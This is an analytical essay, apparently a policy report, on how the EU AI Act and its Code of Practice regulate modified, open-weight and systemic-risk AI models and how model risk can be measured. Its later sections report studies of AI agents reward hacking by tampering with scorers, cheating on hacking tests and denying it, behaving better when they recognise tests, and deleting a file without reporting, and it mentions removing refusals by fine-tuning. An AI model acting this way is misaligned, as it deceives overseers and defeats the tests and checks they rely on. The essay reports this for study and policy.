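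Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, which helps explain why compute is a bad measure here. Someone who wants to undo a model's refusals does not have to teach it chemistry or programming, because it already has those abilities. The most worrying modifications may therefore be among those that need the least compute.

Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that uses hate speech from the website 4chan to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. They argue that if the organisation is not a provider, nobody has to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original developer did not make the change and a chatbot that spreads hatred is not a high-risk system.

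The original developer probably has more duties than this suggests. The Commission shifts responsibility above the one-third threshold partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should consider smaller modifications in its own risk assessment, at least where they are as predictable as the removal of refusals. But it can only assess the general type of modification, because it will not know about this particular chatbot. If the original model has no systemic risk, the developer does not have to make this assessment at all.

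### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to look directly at what the modification did. Theirs is one of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, and it treats a change in behaviour as one possible reason to call a model new. Their preferred method uses the four ability scores that Burden and colleagues developed for measuring generality. Testers score both versions of the model and add up the differences:

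d = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If fine-tuning on legal texts raises comprehension from 4.2 to 4.5, lowers reasoning from 4.0 to 3.6 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, d is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The law would treat the model as new if d exceeded some limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a limit because they consider it a policy choice. They prefer adding the differences to using only the largest one because successive changes in the same direction add up, which would help a regulator notice a long series of small modifications.

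This measure would detect the change from V3 to R1 if the scores rose enough. But it could miss the removal of safeguards, because a model that has stopped refusing may reason and read exactly as well as before, making d zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a method for measuring such changes to future work.

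They also discuss a measure that compares the two models' answers question by question:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. If the models agree 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, they exceed chance by 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so κ is 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues think κ depends too much on the choice of questions to represent a general-purpose model's overall behaviour. That dependence is useful for safety, however, because a regulator could choose questions about dangerous requests and see whether the modified model answers them differently.

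Both methods require much more work than counting operations. To reduce that work, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments on common techniques. For example, researchers could store several models at 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit precision and measure how much each model's abilities change. If the precision reliably predicts the change, companies could use it as a simpler substitute for full testing. The substitute would have to differ between techniques, since quantisation can change behaviour without any further training.

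According to the Joint Research Centre, its experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission chose a test based on compute and applied it only to changes made by someone other than the original provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues would use the same behavioural test whoever made the change. Under the guidelines, a provider's own later changes to a model never create a new model, however differently it behaves. The practical effect is limited, because the provider must keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

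### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who studies operations management, would keep the one-third rule and add a second way to become a provider. The modifier would carry out a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong. The idea comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank them by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are. If either the compute or the scan indicates a substantial change, the modifier becomes a provider unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary. Hacker and Holweg's examples show how the scan would work:

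| Modification | Would the modifier probably become a model provider? |
|---|---|
| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | No |
| Retrieval from the files of a nuclear oversight agency | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | No |
| Fine-tuning on hate speech or heavily biased data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on news reports that name people accused of crimes | Yes, because the model may falsely accuse someone |
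| A system prompt that tells the model to produce hate speech | Yes |

An increase in ordinary risks would bring only the basic duties for models. The heavier ones would apply if the modification affected systemic risk.

The hybrid test is better than the Commission's at separating harmless changes from dangerous ones, and a small firm could afford it. But it relies on prediction, and Hacker and Holweg themselves describe emergent misalignment as unexpected, so someone who only reads the fine-tuning data may not predict it. Testing the finished model would be more reliable, but Hacker and Holweg reject requiring this for every fine-tune as too burdensome. A short, standard set of safety questions that the modifier runs before and after fine-tuning might be a workable compromise. The hybrid test also relies on the modifier to conduct the scan, though the modifier has an interest in finding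 nothing, and a person who removes safeguards on purpose will not conduct one.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Article 25 treats those who modify high-risk systems as providers. Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy, with support from Recital 109, but accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the point. The analogy is weakest for prompts and retrieval, where nobody has altered the model. They partly concede this: if a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual and a worker is hurt, they would leave the case to liability law because the fault is in the system rather than the model.

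### What suppliers and customers can know

Most companies that build on a model will remain outside the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, so they depend on the model's provider for information. Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider to give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their systems. According to Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, the maker of a hiring tool should receive a description of the model and its limits, use it to assess the tool's risks, and then write instructions for employers. If the provider's description is vague, the risk assessment and the instructions will be too.

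Each company sees only part of what happens. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also see the requests and any data customers use to fine-tune the model through its service. But it may not know that a request is part of a hiring process or what the employer did with the answer. The maker of the hiring tool knows the applicants, the instructions and often the outcome, but it usually cannot inspect the training data and, if the model is closed, cannot inspect the weights either.

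Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. It is also unclear whether providers must look for modifications themselves, which would be difficult or impossible for a provider that serves many customers through a programming interface.

If a modification makes a system high-risk, Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to give the new one information and technical access. The original provider can avoid this by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, and it has no such exception. Schnurr considers it unsettled whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses still owes help as a component supplier. The maker of a hiring tool should therefore settle this in its contract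 before building the tool.

Hacker and Holweg suggest that when something goes wrong, investigators run the same request on the original and the modified model. If only the modified one produces the harmful answer, the modification is the likely cause. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility if the developer has kept the original model available. The test is less conclusive if the original had a weakness that appeared only after harmless-looking fine-tuning.

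### Open-weight models

Providers of open-weight models have fewer duties if the model has no systemic risk and meets the Act's conditions for open-source release. They need not write the technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

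To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research, or that require a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. It also excludes models provided in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data. A licence may contain proportionate safety restrictions.

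The exemptions rest on the benefits of open research and on the idea that publication already makes a model transparent. They do not extend to models with systemic risk, because openness helps outsiders examine a dangerous model but does not make it less dangerous. Teichmann gives another reason for the exemptions, which is that a provider who has released the weights no longer controls their use, so responsibility should move to whoever deploys the model. This works when the deployer is a hospital or bank that a regulator can find, but not when it is a criminal running the model at home.

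For a model with systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing and reducing the risk throughout the model's life. The Commission can demand further safeguards and even a recall. A provider that runs a closed model can comply within hours by adding a filter or switching the model off. A provider that has published the weights can remove them from its own page, but existing copies will keep working, and nobody has to install an improved version. This provider also receives no record of what people ask the model, so it will learn of serious incidents only if someone else reports them.

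A developer can also exclude use of its model in the EU. If it does so clearly, and a company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small European firm could then have to document training it did not carry out.

Developers largely lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so the most useful safeguards are those they apply beforehand. For example, a developer could remove material on cyberattacks from the training data. The model could still be harmful, because a model that is good at programming may be able to work out some of what is missing.

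Removing data is still harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because users have to teach the model what it lacks instead of switching off a refusal. But someone with a collection of cyberattack material could fine-tune the published model on it, and would almost certainly stay far below the one-third line. Removing data would also not take a model out of the upper level, because the European Commission does not accept a provider's mitigations as an argument that its model poses no systemic risk.

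## What must developers of the most capable models do, and does it rest on safety research?

The AI Act sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines, so most of the practical detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code draws heavily on safety research, including work on how people could lose control of a model. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

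### The duties and the Code

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies and people who build on or use the model. A model that lets amateurs break into widely used software would probably qualify, unlike a faulty spam filter in one firm.

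Article 55, which is on the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page, gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
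- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A provider may follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

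Commentators disagree about how much legal protection the Code gives. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both state that following it creates a presumption of conformity, so the regulator would have to assume compliance until it had evidence of a breach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only harmonised standards create this presumption. Article 55 supports that reading, because it mentions the presumption only for standards. The difference may seldom matter, because the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but a signatory that follows the Code could still lose a case.

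### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright another way. The list may be incomplete, since the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* gives a total of 29 and the Commission warns that some signatures take time to appear.

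Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, and none of them is on the Commission's list. A company that doesn't sign still has all its duties under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it sells in the EU, but it must work out its own way to meet them.

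The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and many of the smaller signatories probably have no such models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting say they assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 providers. They wanted the Commission to update the compute threshold or find other ways to keep the number that low.

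### Cyber offence from framework to release

Suppose a signatory is developing a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and address risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. In the framework, the company sets the points during development at which it will run quick tests, and forecasts when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

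The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. It cannot leave out cyber offence, because Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, make four risks compulsory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
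- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents and discrimination. It writes scenarios for each risk. In one, a gang with little expertise uses the model to attack hospitals. In another, a skilled group uses it to attack many more networks than the group could before.

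Next, the company analyses the risk. It gathers general information, for instance from incident databases and interviews with experts, and tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. Testers must be at least as skilled at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario, so they may have to give it hacking tools, let it run for a long time and use a version with few safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most such evaluations.

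Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The European Commission notes that most of the leading evaluators are based outside the EU. It plans to propose criteria for them and to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027.

The company combines this evidence in a risk model, which traces how the harm would come about. Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks on hospitals a year and 5% succeed, so 10 succeed. If the new model raised attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8%, 24 would succeed. At €2 million of damage per successful attack, the model would add €28 million of expected damage a year. These inputs would be rough guesses, and the Code also accepts a verbal estimate such as "moderate". It is far from clear that anyone can measure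 such risks well enough to rely on the result.

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also describes the safeguards that each tier would require. An invented set for cyber offence might look like this:

| Tier | Simulated network attacks that the model completes | Safeguards |
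|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | 20% to 49% | Also filters and monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | 50% to 79% | Also access for vetted organisations only |
| 4 | 80% or more | No release until stronger safeguards exist |

Suppose the model completes 42% of the attacks. The company has to add a safety margin, because its testers may have missed something, the model may improve after release and the safeguards may fail. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the company treats the score as 52% and applies the safeguards for tier 3. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

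Limiting access to a model can prevent hospitals and public authorities from using it to find and repair their own weaknesses. The Commission complains that providers often do not explain how they choose who gets access, which may exclude European defenders. It has promised a blueprint with suggested criteria by the end of 2026, but the blueprint will not create new obligations.

The company must also protect the weights from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. It has to guard against insiders and against an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model less capable than one already available for download is exempt from the security measures, which makes sense because a thief would gain little. These measures also end if the company publishes the weights.

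By the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company does not need to wait for approval, unlike the maker of a pacemaker. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith.

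After release, the company monitors how people use the model. If it wants to add a tool that would materially improve the model's hacking ability, it has to complete a new assessment before offering the tool to customers. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

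| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines only help if the company finds out that its model was involved, which proved to be a practical problem in 2026.

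### Who inside the company is responsible

Many of these steps require somebody to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the people who run research or product development usually want to release the model. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, examines how companies should interpret this commitment. The Code suggests who could fill each role:

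| Role | Who could hold it | Possible task in the hacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee | Ask whether the 10-point margin is enough |
| Ownership | The heads of research and product | Apply the safeguards and respond to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not run research or product development | Conduct and challenge the risk assessment |
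| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Check whether the company followed its own framework |

Banks use a similar division of roles, often called the three lines of defence. The Commission's study relates the commitment to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The study concentrates on how roles are allocated, because that part needs the most clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. Companies are also supposed to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a culture in which employees can object without fear of retaliation.

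The case for internal auditors is fairly strong. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors can check the model, the products built on it and the company's decision-making, and can keep doing so as the model changes. An outside evaluator with a few weeks' access to the model will see much less of this. But auditors and risk officers can help only if managers listen to them, and the Code does not give the chief risk officer a veto over a release.

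### Where the requirements come from

Much of the Code turns existing company promises into a common minimum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that 16 developers promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos explains that the Code's frameworks correspond to these company policies, and that its Model Reports correspond to the system cards developers publish with new models.

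Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft of the safety measures with companies' own documents and found that most of the measures had a precedent at five or more companies. This is good evidence against the complaint that officials invented the requirements without knowing how developers work. It is weaker evidence that developers were already following these measures, because a company can write a policy and not follow it. A practice may also be common because it is cheap, so borrowing from the industry carries a risk.

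The Commission appointed independent experts, rather than officials or company employees, to lead the drafting of the chapter. The chairs were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs worked with them. According to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that took part, nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics, member states and civil society groups. The Commission published the result on 10 July 2025.

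The Code clearly shows the influence of safety research. Evaluators have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The suggested methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it. For security, the Code refers to a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that several of the Code's risk sources, such as collusion between AI systems, closely match the problems of agents.

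### Does the law ignore alignment and control?

In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, a commentary for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Khutsishvili (2025) argues that the Act uses the vocabulary of AI safety without its substance. In her view, it treats systemic risk as a settled concept but does not engage with alignment, control or corrigibility. Alignment means making a model's goals match what people intend, control means keeping a model within limits even if its goals are wrong, and corrigibility means that a model lets people correct it or switch it off.

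This is a fair description of Articles 3(65) and 55, which mention none of these ideas. Recital 110 refers to problems of control and alignment with human intent, but a recital creates no duties. But as a criticism of the whole regime, it is mostly wrong, because the Code covers all three ideas. The Code defines loss of control in terms of people's ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is very close to corrigibility. Providers must consider misalignment, power-seeking, resistance to changes in a model's goals and the ability to evade oversight. The security measures treat the model as a possible insider threat and require sandboxes to make it harder for a model to copy its own weights to the outside.

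Khutsishvili argued two months after the Code appeared that it left the core problems unsolved. She is right in one respect. Providers following the Code have to look for misalignment, but the Code cannot specify how to detect it reliably or prevent it, because researchers do not fully know how. For example, its list of possible safeguards includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, but such guarantees are still a research goal for large language models.

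She also objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of the model and neglects the setting in which people use it. The Code partly addresses this too, by calling for providers to consider factors such as the number of users, the level of human oversight, the tools the model can access and the balance between attackers and defenders. But a provider can consider only the settings it can foresee, and another company may use the model in a very different one.

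Other critics think the Code pays too much attention to AI safety. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, the drafters argued over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. The four risks that developers must consider mostly reflect traditional safety concerns, and fundamental rights appear only briefly, under manipulation.

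This objection is stronger than Khutsishvili's. Suppose a model ranks job applicants unfairly whenever recruiters use it as a chatbot. Discrimination is one of the Code's examples, so the provider has to consider it. But weaker models can be biased too, so the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Before the Act was final, Kutterer asked whether its definition would exclude known risks of smaller models in this way. If it does, the provider can drop the risk from the rest of the process, however many applicants the model harms.

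### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In *Regulating Uncertainty* (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2025), Carey argues that the concept of systemic risk "generates more uncertainty than it resolves". Carey compares it with systemic risk in finance, where the failure of one institution can bring down others. Economists can study that process in past crises, such as the one that began with American mortgages. The systemic risks of AI are more speculative and depend on how models interact with society as a whole. Carey thinks legislators used the term as a stand-in for not knowing what general-purpose models might do.

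The article identifies three consequences: the law makes uncertainty permanent, leaves private companies to define the risk, and creates a gap in oversight between models and systems. A product can cause a systemic risk in practice but escape close oversight because it is not on the high-risk list. Carey also objects that the law treats a model as either having systemic risk or not, which abandons the principle that duties should grow with the danger.

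Duties can vary more within the upper level than the last complaint suggests. Under the Code, the depth of the assessment and the strength of the safeguards depend on the risk. In the example above, a model in tier 1 needs far less protection than one in tier 3. The blind spot is also smaller than it looks, because the model's provider has to consider how others might build the model into their products. The remaining gap is the one that affects the open chatbot, whose own provider may have no high-risk duties for it.

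Carey is only partly right that companies define the risk. A signatory cannot decide that cyberattacks or loss of control do not count, but it does choose the tiers, the tests, the safety margin and the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and it must justify these choices to the AI Office. A rival whose identical model also completes 42% of the attacks could choose a margin of 5 points. The resulting 47% falls in tier 2, so the rival could offer the model to everyone while the first company serves only vetted organisations.

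Martino Lena found such a choice in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Under this cautious rule, if the model in the example had refused 12 of every 100 attacks, its score would have risen from 42% to 54%, putting it in tier 3 even without a margin. The same system card reports that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less reliable. OpenAI released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. Another company could reasonably have decided to wait, and the Code does not settle which decision would be right.

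The model rules also create legal uncertainty. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI and edited a legal commentary on the rules, says that many of their most consequential provisions can reasonably be read in more than one way.

It still makes sense to keep the duties flexible, because if legislators had written a fixed list of hacking tests into the Act in 2024, those tests might already be saturated. The Code instead requires methods that are at least state of the art, so the duty becomes more demanding as research improves. This is close to the "anticipatory governance" Khutsishvili proposes, which combines foresight, experiments and regular revision. The Code already requires companies to forecast their models' capabilities and review their frameworks at least once a year. Making every legal category provisional would go too far, because the Commission could hardly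 fine a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was still unsettled.

Flexibility works less well for setting how much risk a company may impose on others. Better research can show how likely a model is to help someone attack a hospital, but it cannot determine what likelihood the public should accept. Companies have no special expertise in that question, and they profit from a higher limit. This part of Carey's argument holds even if every signatory follows the Code perfectly.

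The Commission could narrow the companies' discretion without amending the Act. The chairs recommended reviewing and updating the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and asked the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime. The office also leads a taskforce of signatories, where in July 2026 it discussed how information about real-world use could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A useful next step would be to set a common minimum tier for cyber offence, with a minimum safety margin, so that two companies with the same model would have to start from the same level of protection.

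## Can a model's risk be measured well enough to judge it acceptable?

Whoever sets the limit on acceptable risk also needs an estimate of the risk. Tests of general-purpose models can compare one model with another and prove that some dangerous abilities exist, but they cannot yet prove that a severe failure is rare enough to accept.

### Probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a tester would ideally measure both. Testers can count how often a model fails, but the harm from each failure depends mostly on things outside the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. In a real company, the other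 team would lose a few minutes if it had a copy of the file, and perhaps weeks of work if it did not.

Users' complaints give some idea of how severe AI agents' misbehavior is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and labels them with a language model. It rates 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance. Nobody knows how many tasks went well in the same period, so the 3.4% is a share of complaints, not the probability of severe harm.

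*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the probability of harm depends on which event one counts. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice once in 100 million conversations, and people have a million conversations with it a day. The chance that any one conversation does harm is 0.000001%, while the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 97%. Both figures are correct, but a provider that wants a low classification will prefer the first.

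### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound falls slowly compared with the number of times people use a popular model:

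| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for the middle row from 300,000 to about 474,000. For the last row, a company running 1,000 ten-second trials at once would need almost a year to finish, and would probably have replaced the model by then.

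These numbers are also optimistic because they depend on assumptions that rarely hold for language models. The trials have to be independent, but 300,000 rewordings of 300 questions provide far less evidence than 300,000 separate questions. The tests also have to resemble real use. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to a prompt's form made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Testing only one form of each request would have missed this.

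Finally, nobody may be trying to cause the failure. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. In the November 2026 round, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the most resistant of 24 models gave way in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, someone with a 0.3% chance each time who tried 1,000 times would succeed with a probability of

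1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

An attacker who learned from each failed attempt would probably need fewer tries, and could then reuse or share the wording that worked. A model's low failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore poor evidence about deliberate misuse.

### Getting a model to do its best

To find out whether a model is capable of something dangerous, testers have to get the best performance out of it, a process researchers call elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model tools and let it compute for longer. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless, as when DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom of a ranking because it kept running out of tokens. The number of attempts also matters. If a model can break into a system in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually record a failure, but a criminal who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding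 at least once.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tries to measure the most a model can do. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested OpenAI's models on this network with their cyber safeguards switched off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test.

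Successes like these are much more informative than failures. Twelve successes out of twelve put the true success rate in that setting above 78%, with 95% confidence, while twelve failures would still allow a rate of up to 22%, which a better prompt or tool might raise further. Because the safeguards were off, the successes show what someone could do with GPT-6.2 Astra after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards. Judging the risk from the public version also requires a separate estimate of how likely such theft or bypass is.

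Capability tests can also overstate what a model can do, because models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. All but one of the models cheated under these instructions. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from files in the testing infrastructure. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

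An earlier audit found cheating in only 3.4% of successful attempts, compared with 37.1% in Dreadnode's experiment. The figures are not directly comparable because the models and conditions differed, but the gap suggests that many published hacking scores are too high. Some of the cheating is also worrying in itself, because a model that finds the answer by probing the test's computers has shown a skill that an attacker could use, even though it has not solved the set problem.

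### From what a model can do to what it does

Capability gives a limit on the harm a model could do, while the harm it actually does depends on its propensities. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures one propensity for 20 models. Its test of reward hacking counts how often an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan averages the results over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. The rates vary enormously:

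| Model or group | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google's worst model cheated almost eight times as often as its best, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A regulator therefore cannot safely judge a model by its developer's record or by results for an earlier version. Results for one propensity also do not predict results for another. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

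The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar scores may be due to chance. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be explained by chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, which is a reason for other organisations to repeat the work.

Even the best score is high by the standards of the earlier calculation. An agent that cheated in 0.8% of a million daily tasks would cheat 8,000 times a day. The real number could be much lower if most everyday tasks offer less opportunity to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, or higher in companies that reward speed and rarely check results. The tracker is useful for choosing between models, but it does not give a rate that a regulator could multiply by the number of uses.

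Propensities also change with instructions. In the Dreadnode experiment, the strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Kouremetis reports that it cut the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more with stricter instructions, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is not a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five of the leading models the UK institute tested cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

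A more basic difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. The testers will then measure a rate of

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

which is a twentieth of the true rate. More trials do not help. A million of them would give the testers a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

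The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Better test results can therefore be ambiguous. When the UK institute replayed a cyber test that had gone wrong in July 2026, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or study records of real use, but those records exist only after a model is released or used inside the company.

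### Failures that spread between agents

Most evaluations test one model at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how misleading single-agent results can be. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models.

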